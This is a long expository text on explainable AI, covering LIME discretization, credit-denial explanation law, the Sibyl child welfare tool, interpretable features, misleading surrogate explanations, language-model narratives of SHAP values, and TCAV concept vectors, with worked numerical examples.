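| 25 | 50 | 0.33 | +0.07 |
| 20 | 30 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.60 | −0.20 |

In the second sample, income appears to have no influence, although the model uses nothing else. In the third, the applicant's income appears to count in favour of acceptance. All the outputs in the three samples are genuine. LIME gives nearby rows extra weight, but this would not help if it measured distance on the ones and zeros, because everyone outside the range would then be equally far away.

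Sokol and Flach derive the general result for ordinary least squares, a stripped-down version of LIME's fitting step. Take two columns and leave out the constant term. Let p be the share of rows matching the applicant on the first column that also match on the second, and let q be the share of rows matching on the second that also match on the first. If a₁ and a₂ are the model's average outputs for all the rows that match on the first and second column, the two weights satisfy

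$$w_1 + p\,w_2 = a_1, \qquad q\,w_1 + w_2 = a_2.$$

For example, if p is 1/2, q is 1/3, a₁ is 0.8 and a₂ is 0.6, then w₁ is 0.6 and w₂ is 0.4. The model and the boundaries of the ranges affect the weights only through these four numbers. Rows that match on neither column have no effect unless the sum includes a constant, as it does in the income example.

Two different sets of ranges can therefore produce the same explanation. Sokol and Flach show this with 24 evenly spaced points, which they divide once ignoring the model's predictions and once along the model's boundary. After they add six points to the second version, p is 1/2 and q is 1/3 in both. If the average outputs also match, the explanations are identical.

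They conclude that someone could manipulate an explanation with a "specially crafted, yet perfectly valid" set of ranges and data. A lender that explains its own refusals chooses both. They also warn that small changes in these choices can sometimes produce opposite explanations by accident, even if the lender is honest.

### Ranges that follow the model

Sokol and Flach recommend considering the model's outputs when choosing the ranges, and they use decision trees to do this. A tree-fitting algorithm tries many cuts and keeps the one that best separates different outputs. In the income example, it would cut near 32,000, separating the applicants the model refuses from those it accepts.

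They score a set of ranges by how uniform the outputs are within each group. For a yes-or-no decision, they use Gini impurity. If the model refuses a share r of the people in a group, its impurity is

$$r(1-r) + (1-r)r = 2r(1-r).$$

This is 0 when the model treats everyone in the group alike and 0.5 when it refuses exactly half. The score for the whole set is the average over its groups, weighted by the number of people in each. For the original sample of 100 people, the scores are:

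| How the explanation describes income | Number of groups | Average impurity |
|---|---|---|
| The four quartile ranges | 4 | 0.12 |
| In the applicant's range or outside it | 2 | 0.45 |
| Below 32,000 or not | 2 | 0.00 |

Most of the damage comes from merging the other three ranges, which puts the lowest earners in the same group as the highest.

Sokol and Flach compared quartiles with trees on four public data sets. Two were for classification (types of wine and breast cancer diagnoses) and two were for predicting a number (Boston house prices and the progress of diabetes). For the numerical predictions, they replaced Gini impurity with the mean squared error within each group. They tested ranges drawn from the whole data set and ranges drawn separately around each case. The separate ranges used only points whose distance from the case was within 30% of the greatest distance between any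 two points in the data.

Trees reached a similar level of uniformity with far fewer groups, especially when fitted around a single case. For the two numerical data sets, the paper gives the number of groups a tree needed to outperform the quartile ranges, even before the step that reduces them to ones and zeros:

| Data set | Ranges drawn from | Groups used by quartiles | Groups a tree needed to do better |
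|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | all the data | 441 | 80 |
| House prices | points near each case | 337 | 64 |
| Diabetes | all the data | 428 | 224 |
| Diabetes | points near each case | 245 | 112 |

The comparison favours trees by design. Their fitting algorithm minimises almost the same quantity that the test measures, and Sokol and Flach scored them on the data used to fit them, while quartiles are calculated without using the outputs. The experiment also had no black box. Sokol and Flach used the true answers in the data in place of a model's predictions, and argue that this does not affect the validity of the test. The experiment does show that trees can follow a complicated pattern with fewer groups, but it did not test whether people understand the resulting explanations better.

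A tree with 80 groups is too large to show an applicant, but the applicant needs only the tests that lead to their own group, and perhaps the nearest group with a different result. That comparison is close to what the CJEU suggested, but it has to be accurate. If the highest refused income in the sample is 31,600 and the lowest accepted one is 32,200, a tree that splits halfway between them sets the threshold at 31,900. An applicant who returns with an income of 31,950 could be refused again. The lender can prevent this by running the model on the altered application before making any promise.

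Trees are also poor at representing rules that combine columns, because each test uses only one column. If a model refuses people whose debts exceed 40% of their income, a tree on debt and income needs many tests to approximate the rule. Adding a column for debt as a share of income would reduce the rule to a single test that many borrowers could understand.

### Familiar reasons that may be false

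In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, require lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. JD Supra's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials* explains that a sample form attached to the rule lists 23 standard reasons lenders can use and has a space for others. Almost anyone can understand a standard reason such as "insufficient credit references", but the list may not include the reason a complex model refused an applicant.

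The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, addressed this problem in two circulars. Its *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) stated that a lender can't use the excuse that its model is too complicated to understand. The circular also warned that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model. Lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible for some models. In the income example, a lender that relied on the second sample would find a weight of zero for income and leave the only real reason off the notice.

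The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with the list of standard reasons. The CFPB held that a lender must name the real factor behind a refusal, even if it surprises the applicant. Suppose an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession. Giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably break the law, even if the lender believes that profession matters because it affects future earnings. The applicant might then look for a better-paid job in the same profession, which would not change the factor that led to the refusal. A reason can also be too vague, as "purchasing history" probably would be if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of the kinds of shops they used.

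US law requires a lender's explanation to be sound but not very complete. The lender must name the principal factors accurately, but it doesn't have to explain how or why they counted against the applicant. When refusing the person who earns 30,000, the lender could truthfully give "insufficient income" as the reason and leave out the threshold. The CJEU requires more, because the company must explain how it used the data.

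The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. In its notice, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". Lenders must still give specific reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B. The official commentary on the rule's sample forms also states that a lender can't comply by ticking the closest reason on the list. Diane Thompson of the NCLC, a consumer law organisation, noted that companies still risk private lawsuits.

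Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. When an organisation uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Annex III lists credit scoring among the high-risk uses. According to Data Protection Report, the first question about the Act that a national court referred to the CJEU concerned this kind of right.

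It is uncertain whether refused applicants can use Article 86 yet. Amendments published in July 2026 postponed the obligations for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it is not directly delayed. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the delayed part of Chapter III. Until a court or the legislature settles the question, a customer in CK's position has a firmer claim under the GDPR.

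## Rewording a child welfare risk model for social workers

In the United States, teachers and other people who suspect child abuse report it to a local child protection agency. Screeners at the agency decide whether to investigate each report or only record it. A wrong decision can leave a child in danger or put a family through a harmful, needless investigation. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a year's work with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a machine learning model to help with these decisions.

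The model gives each child a risk score from 1 to 20, which reflects the predicted chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. It is a linear model with 461 inputs, such as the ages of the child and parents, earlier referrals and court cases. Screeners have only a few minutes for each case, which is too little time to read 461 weights.

Zytek and colleagues first gave three teams of screeners real past referrals with the score but no explanation. The teams worked as usual, discussing each case for five to ten minutes and weighing "risk factors" against "protective factors". They tended to ignore the score when it differed from their own judgement. One team did not understand the score well enough to use it and wanted to know where it came from.

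The researchers then built Sibyl, a tool that explains the model's scores on several screens. The main screen lists the model's inputs, each with a bar for its contribution to the score. Sibyl computes these contributions with SHAP, a method that assigns each input a share of the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. Other screens let the user change an input and see the new score, show the input values that were common among past cases with a given score, or rank the inputs by overall importance.

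Twelve data scientists and social scientists tried Sibyl first, followed by 13 screeners. Both groups read descriptions from real referrals, with the names changed, and decided whether to investigate. The screeners completed 73 case analyses and found the list of contributions helpful in 91.8% of them. They found no other screen helpful in more than 20.5% of the analyses, and nobody called the overall ranking helpful.

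The first group, who had no experience of child welfare, found the list helpful almost as often (90.7% of 75 analyses). But they said they had relied on the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for the screeners. One who did not understand a case description chose to "completely defer to the model". People can evidently call an explanation helpful without being able to judge the prediction it explains.

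The study did not measure whether Sibyl improved anyone's decisions. Sibyl displayed synthetic values to protect families' privacy, so there were no real outcomes to compare decisions with. The most common reason screeners gave for trusting the model was that the score agreed with their intuition (10 of 41 answers), which is not evidence that the score was right.

### Readable words that still confused people

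Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues looked back on this project and four others in *The Need for Interpretable Features* (2022). They concluded that most of the screeners' confusion and distrust came from the model's features (its inputs) rather than the type of model or explanation. People had chosen these features by hand and named them in English, which would make them interpretable by the usual definitions, but one still read "role of child is sibling is FALSE".

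Sibyl's final version states only things that are true of the child, so "child has siblings: FALSE" becomes "child does not have siblings". The researchers also replaced "feature" with "factor", the screeners' own word. They dropped "positive contribution", which data scientists use when something raises the score, because a higher risk score is bad news to a screener. Sibyl instead uses "risk factors" for those that raise the score and "protective factors" for those that lower it.

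Some features had problems other than their wording. Some screeners could not see why it mattered that a family received food aid. Another understood the wording but objected that two missing parental dates of birth had lowered a child's score, "which I can't imagine is protective".

The evidence that the features were at fault comes from screeners' comments on a single linear model. Zytek and colleagues did not show screeners the same features in a different kind of model, so the study shows that features can make an otherwise transparent model hard to understand, but not that the type of model is unimportant.

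### The interpretable feature space

Developers usually transform data into whatever form helps the model most, which Zytek and colleagues call the model-ready feature space. They argue that explanations often need a second set of transforms, into an "interpretable feature space" that describes the same case in terms people use. In the notation introduced earlier, the second set of transforms makes up the map h, and the model-ready columns are X.

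They distinguish several properties that are all called "interpretable". A column called "x12" is not readable. "Log(humidity)" is readable, but few people can reason about the logarithm of humidity. The missing dates of birth are understandable but not "meaningful", their term for a feature that users have reason to believe is related to the prediction.

Some of the transforms simply undo what a developer did for the model's benefit. Many models work better with standardised numbers, which state how far a value lies from the average. In the paper's example, which uses data on forests, an elevation of 3,179 metres becomes 0.784. The other values in the example imply an average of about 2,960 metres and a standard deviation of about 280, so

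$$2960 + 280 \times 0.784 \approx 3180 \text{ metres}.$$

Nothing is lost except a little rounding, and the elevation's contribution to the prediction stays the same.

Other transforms lose information. The forest data give the horizontal and vertical distance to the nearest water, and Zytek and colleagues combine 450 and 56 metres into a total distance of 453. Readers grasp one distance faster than two, but the explanation can no longer show whether the model treats vertical and horizontal distance differently. Zytek and colleagues also recommend ranges with a real-world meaning, such as "infant" and "toddler" or "foothills" and "subalpine". These are easier to recognise than ranges of equal width but, like the income ranges, they can hide a model's threshold.

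### Adding up the columns for one attribute

Linear models can't take a category such as "toddler" as input, so developers often use one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column containing a 1 or a 0. Sibyl's first version showed these columns separately. The final version merges them and adds up their contributions.

For a linear model, if SHAP treats the columns as independent, the contribution of column j is its weight times the difference between the child's value and the average value:

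$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j).$$

Suppose a model has four age columns with weights of 3, 1, 0 and −1, and that 10%, 20%, 50% and 20% of children fall into the four groups. (The numbers are invented.) The average of each column is the share of children in that group. For a two-year-old, the contributions are:

| Column | Child's value | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0 | 3 × (0 − 0.1) | −0.3 |
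| 1 to 3 | 1 | 1 × (1 − 0.2) | +0.8 |
| 4 to 12 | 0 | 0 × (0 − 0.5) | 0.0 |
| 13 or over | 0 | −1 × (0 − 0.2) | +0.2 |
| **Age: 1 to 3** | | **sum of the four** | **+0.7** |

With separate columns, a screener would read that not being a baby protects this child and that not being a teenager puts the child at risk. The merged line gives the child's age group and a contribution of +0.7. If the average output is 6.0 and everything else adds 1.1, both versions add up to the model's output of 7.8. The merged line is also accurate by itself, because this age group has a weight of 1, which is 0.7 more than the 0.3 the average child gets from age.

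Merging also prevents users from asking about impossible cases. On Sibyl's what-if screen, a user could set "under 1" to true while "1 to 3" was still true, which described a child in two age groups at once.

Merging is harmless here because the four columns record a single fact. In other cases, adding contributions together can hide one of them. Zytek and colleagues imagine a model of reoffending that raises a person's predicted risk for being black, and a developer who puts race into a broad factor called "socioeconomic factors". If race contributes +1.2 and income −1.0, the reader sees only a harmless-looking +0.2. The total is still correct, so checking it would not reveal the effect of race.

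### When the familiar terms are the raw data

Explanations for non-specialists should not always be more abstract than the model's inputs. In online education, teachers and course designers found it useful to combine measures such as hours of video watched and homework attempts into "participation". But in two other projects, Zytek and colleagues found that the experts wanted less abstraction.

One model helped security analysts find computers infected with malicious programs. Some of these programs generate a long list of internet domains and try each one until they reach the attacker, who has generated the same list and registered one of the domains. The model used signs such as many failed look-ups and random-looking names to detect them. The analysts preferred to see the relevant parts of the raw network logs, because they had to examine the domains a computer had tried to reach. The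 hard part for the designers was tracing each feature back to the right lines of the log.

The other project involved six clinicians with an average of 17.5 years' experience and a model that predicted complications after heart surgery. The clinicians found a patient's original pulse signal more useful than the average pulse that the model received. A steady pulse and one that swings widely can have the same average, and clinicians know how to interpret the difference. The risk of showing the signal is that a clinician may notice a pattern in it and assume that the model used the pattern too, when the model had only the average.

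These reports come from working with users, not from experiments that compared the two forms of explanation. But they fit Sokol and Flach's point that which units work depends on background knowledge.

### When the reader objects to a factor

Rewording cannot make food aid or a missing date of birth seem relevant. A developer could remove such a feature from the model, but Zytek and colleagues warn that this may make predictions worse and prevent the model from finding real patterns that nobody expected. The developer could instead keep the feature and try to explain why it matters. It would be dangerous to keep the feature in the model but leave it out of the explanation.

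In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested how well that deception works. They used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States, with 37 features for each. They asked 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, which features a model should and should not use. The students clearly wanted to exclude race and gender. The features they most wanted the model to use were previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

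Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that went against the students' wishes by using race and gender and ignoring the two features they wanted. It predicted correctly for 83% of the test cases and consisted of if-then rules, so people could read it directly. They also built three sets of rules that imitated its predictions and randomly assigned 41 of the students to see either the model or one of the imitations. Each student said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

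| What the students saw | Agreement with the model | Students who would trust it |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the two wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the two wanted features | 98.2% | 88% |

All three explanations matched the model's predictions almost perfectly, and the students had read a warning that the explanations showed only correlations. Leaving out race and gender was enough to persuade most of the students. Each group had only about ten people, so the difference between 70% and 88% may be chance, but the gap between 10% and 70% is hard to attribute to chance.

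The trick works because other features can stand in for race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can mislead in this way even when it always agrees with the model. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal. The model predicts 1 when x₂ is at least zero, and the explanation predicts 1 when x₁ is at least zero. The explanation has perfect fidelity in the sense that it matches the model's output in every case that can occur, but it is unsound because it uses x₁ where the model uses x₂. Changing x₂ alone and running the model again would reveal the error.

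Six other students could ask for different explanations of the same model, including how it treated defendants of different races or genders. Only one trusted the model. Six students are too few to show how well such questions work, but a reader who can ask about race is harder to mislead than one who sees only the factors the developer chose.

Sibyl's bars show the contributions that SHAP assigns to the model's own inputs, so they are not a substitute model of this kind. But Sibyl shows only ten factors by default, which could leave out an objectionable one. The button for showing the full list is therefore important, even though screeners complained about seeing too many factors.

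### Turning contributions into prose

Readers still have to work out for themselves what a list of factors and bars means. Several research groups now have language models explain it in prose, using contributions that SHAP has already calculated. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o both to write these explanations and to grade them. Without sample texts to imitate, GPT-4o scored 4 out of 4 for accuracy but 2.5 for matching the style users wanted. With five hand-written samples, the style score rose to 3.6 and the accuracy score fell to 3.1.

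Some of that fall came from the grader, which gave every account in one data set zero for accuracy in the two best set-ups, apparently because it could not check phrases such as "the larger file size". Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, proposed a more mechanical check. A second language model extracts each factor's value, its direction (whether it raised or lowered the prediction) and its rank in importance, and a program compares these with the original table. Reasons the writer has added, such as why a factor might matter, need a separate check because the table does not contain them.

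He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, applied this check to 100 accounts by a DeepSeek model, each covering four factors. They deliberately chose the worst of four runs, in which 31 accounts contained at least one error. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked and rewrote the accounts twice, only three failed. Adding an editor that looked for awkward transitions raised the number with reported errors to 28. For example, the editor would suggest grouping the favourable factors together, which reads better but means the factors are no longer listed in order of importance.

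The most recent figures come from Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. Five language models explained 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, schooling and law school admission, using the three most important factors in each. The table shows how often they stated the facts about those factors correctly:

| Language model | Value | Direction | Order |
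|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

In 86% of the cases where the language model got a factor's direction wrong, it presented a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods". In the credit data, for example, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, but GPT-4o mini always described it as a drawback. A language model could easily make the same mistake with missing dates of birth that lower a child's risk score. It would reverse the factor's direction to fit common sense, and the screener would not see the odd effect that should have been questioned.

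These errors also affected some groups more than others. In the promotion data, having one to five years' experience always helped, but GPT-4o mini reversed this effect in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience, so the model got the direction of the most important factor right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Hiding gender from the language model would not solve this, because the error depends on the years of experience. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no such gaps in accuracy between groups.

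## Testing a diagnostic network for doctors' concepts

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. It threatens sight but is treatable. Doctors grade it from photographs of the back of the eye, on a scale from 0 (no disease) to 4 (proliferative). Microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels, are typical of level 1. Scars from pan-retinal laser treatment are associated with level 4 because this is the main treatment for proliferative disease, according to *Collaborative Case #003*, an article for optometrists.

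Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) wanted to know whether a neural network that predicted the level of diabetic retinopathy from a photograph of the retina relied on the same signs as doctors. Their paper, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method for checking this called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). For level 4, the network was sensitive to the signs doctors use for that level and much less sensitive to a sign they don't use.

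For level 1, the network's scores partly differed from the doctors' judgment. They were high for microaneurysms, as expected, but also fairly high for HMA, a kind of lesion more common at level 2. This was consistent with a known fault in the network, which often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor who advised the researchers said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight at level 1.

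The demonstration involved one expert, and the paper does not report retraining the network to see whether its mistakes went away. Agreement with doctors also does not guarantee that a network is reliable. A laser scar shows that someone has already diagnosed and treated the disease, so a network that relied on scars could grade treated eyes well and still miss untreated disease.

### From example photographs to a concept vector

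To define a concept, the user collects a set of examples, such as photographs with microaneurysms, and a set of random photographs. Thirty pictures per concept from a search engine were enough for one of Kim and colleagues' tests. The user runs both sets through the network and records the activations f(x) that each photograph x produces at one layer, l.

A linear classifier then learns to tell the two sets apart. It finds weights w and a constant b such that w · f(x) + b is, as far as possible, positive for the concept examples and negative for the random ones. The boundary is flat, and the concept vector v is the direction perpendicular to it, pointing towards the concept examples and scaled to length 1.

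The rest of the network turns the activations into a score h for each class k, such as "level 1". The directional derivative measures how fast that score rises when the activations move slightly in the direction of v:

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(f(x) + \epsilon v) - h_k(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v.$$

The TCAV score is the share of photographs in the class for which this derivative is positive:

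$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of photographs in class } k \text{ with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of photographs in class } k}.$$

LIME has to fill in the patches it removes from an image. TCAV avoids that problem by changing the activations directly, so testing the concept of an aneurysm doesn't require drawing one on an image of a healthy retina.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons. Two photographs with microaneurysms give the activations (7, 4) and (3, 7), and two random photographs give (4, 0) and (0, 3). The line 3a₁ + 4a₂ = 24.5 separates the pairs with the widest possible margin. The vector (3, 4) is perpendicular to this line and has length 5, so the unit vector is v = (0.6, 0.8).

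Suppose also that the score for level 1 is h = 4a₁ − ½a₂². Its gradient is (4, −a₂), which gives S = 0.6 × 4 − 0.8a₂ = 2.4 − 0.8a₂. For four level 1 photographs:

| Activations | Gradient of the level 1 score | S |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | (4, −1) | +1.6 |
| (6, 2) | (4, −2) | +0.8 |
| (3, 2) | (4, −2) | +0.8 |
| (4, 5) | (4, −5) | −1.6 |

S is positive for three of the four, so the TCAV score is 0.75. It would still be 0.75 if those three values were 0.001, because the score depends only on the sign of each value.

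Any two sets of pictures produce a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the whole procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random pictures each time. They keep a result only if a t-test shows that the average score differs from 0.5, the value that would indicate no consistent influence. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes another version of the test, which compares the concept's scores with those of "concepts" made from random pictures. The original test rejected a high score for "dotted" at one layer of a network that recognises zebras. A score that passes the test is repeatable, but the vector may still represent something other than its label.

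Kim and colleagues also tried TCAV on a problem where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see how much each had depended on the captions, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people who looked at heatmaps of important pixels correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The original paper describes testing people with heatmaps only, although Yeh and colleagues later wrote that people almost always succeeded with TCAV scores.

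### When the explainee chooses the concepts

TCAV does not change the network, so a doctor can test it for any sign for which photographs exist, even long after training. Designers who build a network to decide through named concepts must choose those concepts before training. TCAV largely avoids the vocabulary problem because the person receiving the explanation chooses the concepts.

The drawback is that TCAV gives users results only for concepts they thought to test. LIME's patches could show a student that a model relied on snow even if the student had never considered it, but a TCAV user would have to suspect snow first and collect pictures of it. If the retinopathy network had relied on some quirk of the cameras, testing for medical signs would not have revealed it. Researchers can search for concept vectors without human labels, but then someone has to work out what the vectors mean.

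Yeh and colleagues point out that several concepts may be mildly related to a prediction while the main one is missing from the list. They describe a completeness score for detecting this:

$$\eta = \frac{A_{\text{concepts}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{model}} - A_{\text{random}}}.$$

Here A_model is the network's accuracy, A_random is the accuracy of guessing, and A_concepts is the best accuracy the network can reach when its activations are rebuilt from the concept scores alone. If a network grades 80% of eyes correctly, guessing gets 20%, and the doctor's signs recover 50%, the completeness is 30/60, or 0.5. (These figures are invented.)

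Completeness can fall sharply when a single concept is missing. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that checks whether an odd number of its inputs equal 1, where each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The full set of inputs has a completeness of 1, but removing any one input reduces it to 0, because predicting the model's output from the rest is no better than guessing.

### The examples decide what the vector means

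In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much the results depend on the example pictures. Using one network that recognises 365 kinds of scene, they made two vectors for each of 32 concepts, one from each of two labelled picture collections, ADE20k and Pascal. Both sets of vectors worked well on new pictures from their own collection, ranking a picture with the concept above one without it about 90% of the time. But the two vectors for the same concept pointed in almost unrelated directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged less than 0.1 and was 0.006 for "bag".

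Changing the image collection also changed other kinds of concept explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of concepts to the same network's predictions. The top concepts for "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink with ADE20k, but were plaything and road with Pascal. The researchers suspect this is because the collections differ in content. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. They recommend using examples that resemble the network's training data.

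Two different vectors can give the same TCAV score. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, many directions can separate the same pictures, and a class score may rise along all of them. Still, anyone who describes a direction for "bag" should say which pictures it came from, since other pictures could give a different one.

The choice of contrasting pictures also matters. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and made vectors for signs that dermatologists use. With random pictures as the contrast, the linear classifiers were right only 50% to 65% of the time. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% with pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the sign, but the vector for "regular vascular structures" was then most similar to the one for its opposite, "irregular vascular structures". Nicolson and colleagues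 think this happened because both vectors were made using the same contrasting pictures. Perhaps both partly represented the presence of any visible blood vessels.

Although the TCAV scores from these vectors looked sensible, Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical vectors could give meaningful scores. Irregular signs had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many scores agreed across layers. Their conclusion weakens the retinopathy result for level 4, where the main evidence was also that the scores looked right to an expert.

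A concept's vector can also partly represent a second concept that often occurs with the first. Nicolson and colleagues made artificial pictures in which only triangles could be red, and trained a network to detect striped triangles. The network found every striped triangle in the test pictures, so it probably did not rely on colour, yet "red" got a high TCAV score. The same thing may have happened with level 1 retinopathy. If HMA lesions and microaneurysms often occur in the same eyes, the HMA vector may partly represent microaneurysms.

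A concept's apparent effect can change direction between layers. In the melanoma network, "ruler" (some photographs include one) seemed to raise the melanoma score at one layer and lower it at another, though the classifiers for the two layers were almost equally accurate. In a network trained on ImageNet, layers disagreed completely for only 2.1% of the combinations of class and concept, but Nicolson and colleagues still advise testing several layers.

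### Concepts that are hard to learn, and too many of them

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" suggests that the network recognises toilets first and uses them to recognise bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt that networks usually work in this order. They trained linear classifiers to detect concepts from a network's features and compared their precision with the scene network's, adjusting for how common each category is. The median concept scored 7.6% and the median scene 37.5%. The gap was wider for a set of bird pictures, where the medians were 2.3% for visual features and 65.9% for species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than any of the five main concepts in one method's explanation of it, which ranged from toilet (39.9%) to screen door (9.6%).

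That counts against such explanations but doesn't refute them. A network can combine several weak cues into a confident decision, and a linear classifier will underestimate how well the network represents any concept encoded nonlinearly.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also measured how many concepts people can handle. They recruited 125 people on Mechanical Turk, who ticked the concepts they saw in a picture and then chose which of four scenes the network had predicted. A comparison group saw example pictures for each scene instead of concepts.

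| Explanation | Median time per picture | Concepts present that people noticed | Correct guesses of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

Explanations based on concepts did only slightly better than example pictures and took longer. When people could choose between explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, 82% wanted 8, 16 or 32. Only 6% wanted 64, yet some existing methods use more than a thousand.

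These explanations were weighted sums of concepts, so the study provides little evidence about how well people interpret TCAV scores. An eye doctor checking a handful of familiar signs also has an easier task than a layperson looking for 32 household objects.

### When a concept has no single direction

TCAV assumes that a concept corresponds to one direction in a layer. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) argue that there is no reason to expect this. A network trained to distinguish tigers, zebras, lions and cows isn't trained to separate striped animals from plain ones.

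Suppose the network's activations put tigers near (1, 1), zebras near (−1, −1), lions near (1, −1) and cows near (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but no straight line can separate the two striped animals from the two plain ones. Many researchers now compute a concept vector by subtracting the average activations for random pictures from the average for concept examples. If the plain animals take the place of the random pictures here, both averages are (0, 0), so the difference is zero and gives no direction.

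Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the vector with a region, which can have a curved boundary and several separate parts. Their score, TCAR, is the share of a class whose activations fall inside the region. They compared both scores with the share of each class that really has the concept, according to human labels:

| Data | Correlation for TCAR | Correlation for TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
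| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

The comparison favours TCAR because TCAR measures whether a concept is present in a class, while TCAV measures whether the class score rises with the concept. A network could encode the wing colour of every crow without using it. TCAR would then be high, and TCAV would correctly be low. The regions still show that a network can encode a concept clearly without giving it a single direction.

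Defenders of the linear approach can reply that the assumption is easy to check. In the example with four animals, no linear classifier could get more than three of the four groups right, so the user would notice the problem. By contrast, Nicolson and colleagues' classifiers for "striped" were more than 96% accurate at every layer they tested in a network trained on ImageNet. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which simple linear classifiers found meaningful directions, and Kim and colleagues never required an interpretation to be perfect.

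The answer may depend on the layer. *Cause and Effect* (2021) argues that early layers may not be abstract enough to separate a concept linearly, while later ones may already have mixed it into something larger. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) adds that TCAV makes a second linear approximation, which the classifier's accuracy can't check. The derivative S treats the rest of the network as linear, so it may not predict the effect of a larger change in the concept. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that recover concepts, includes multidimensional flat subspaces and curved surfaces as well as single directions, but it doesn't test the curved methods on unordered concepts such as animals.

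### Steadier scores and a stricter audit

Even where a good direction exists, the choice of random pictures adds noise. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved that under mild conditions the vector's variance falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. In most of their experiments, however, the TCAV score did not stabilize as N grew. When S is close to zero for some inputs, a tiny change in the vector flips the sign of S for those inputs, however precise the vector is. They recommend splitting the random pictures into batches and averaging the scores. Repeated runs remain common practice. *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI* (2026) used 500 runs to explain models that predict where species live.

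In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) argue against splitting the pictures into batches, because smaller batches give noisier vectors. They propose computing one vector from all the pictures and replacing each yes-or-no vote with a graded one, Φ(S/τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ is the standard deviation of S that comes from the choice of pictures. A photograph with S = 0 then counts as half a vote. If τ is 0.8 for all four photographs in the two-neuron example, their votes are 0.98, 0.84, 0.84 and 0.02, and the score falls from 0.75 to 0.67.

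Schnoor and colleagues prove that, if the noise is normally distributed, a graded vote can match the average of the batches with no more variance. This is a good argument against splitting the data into batches, but neither repair changes what the vector represents.

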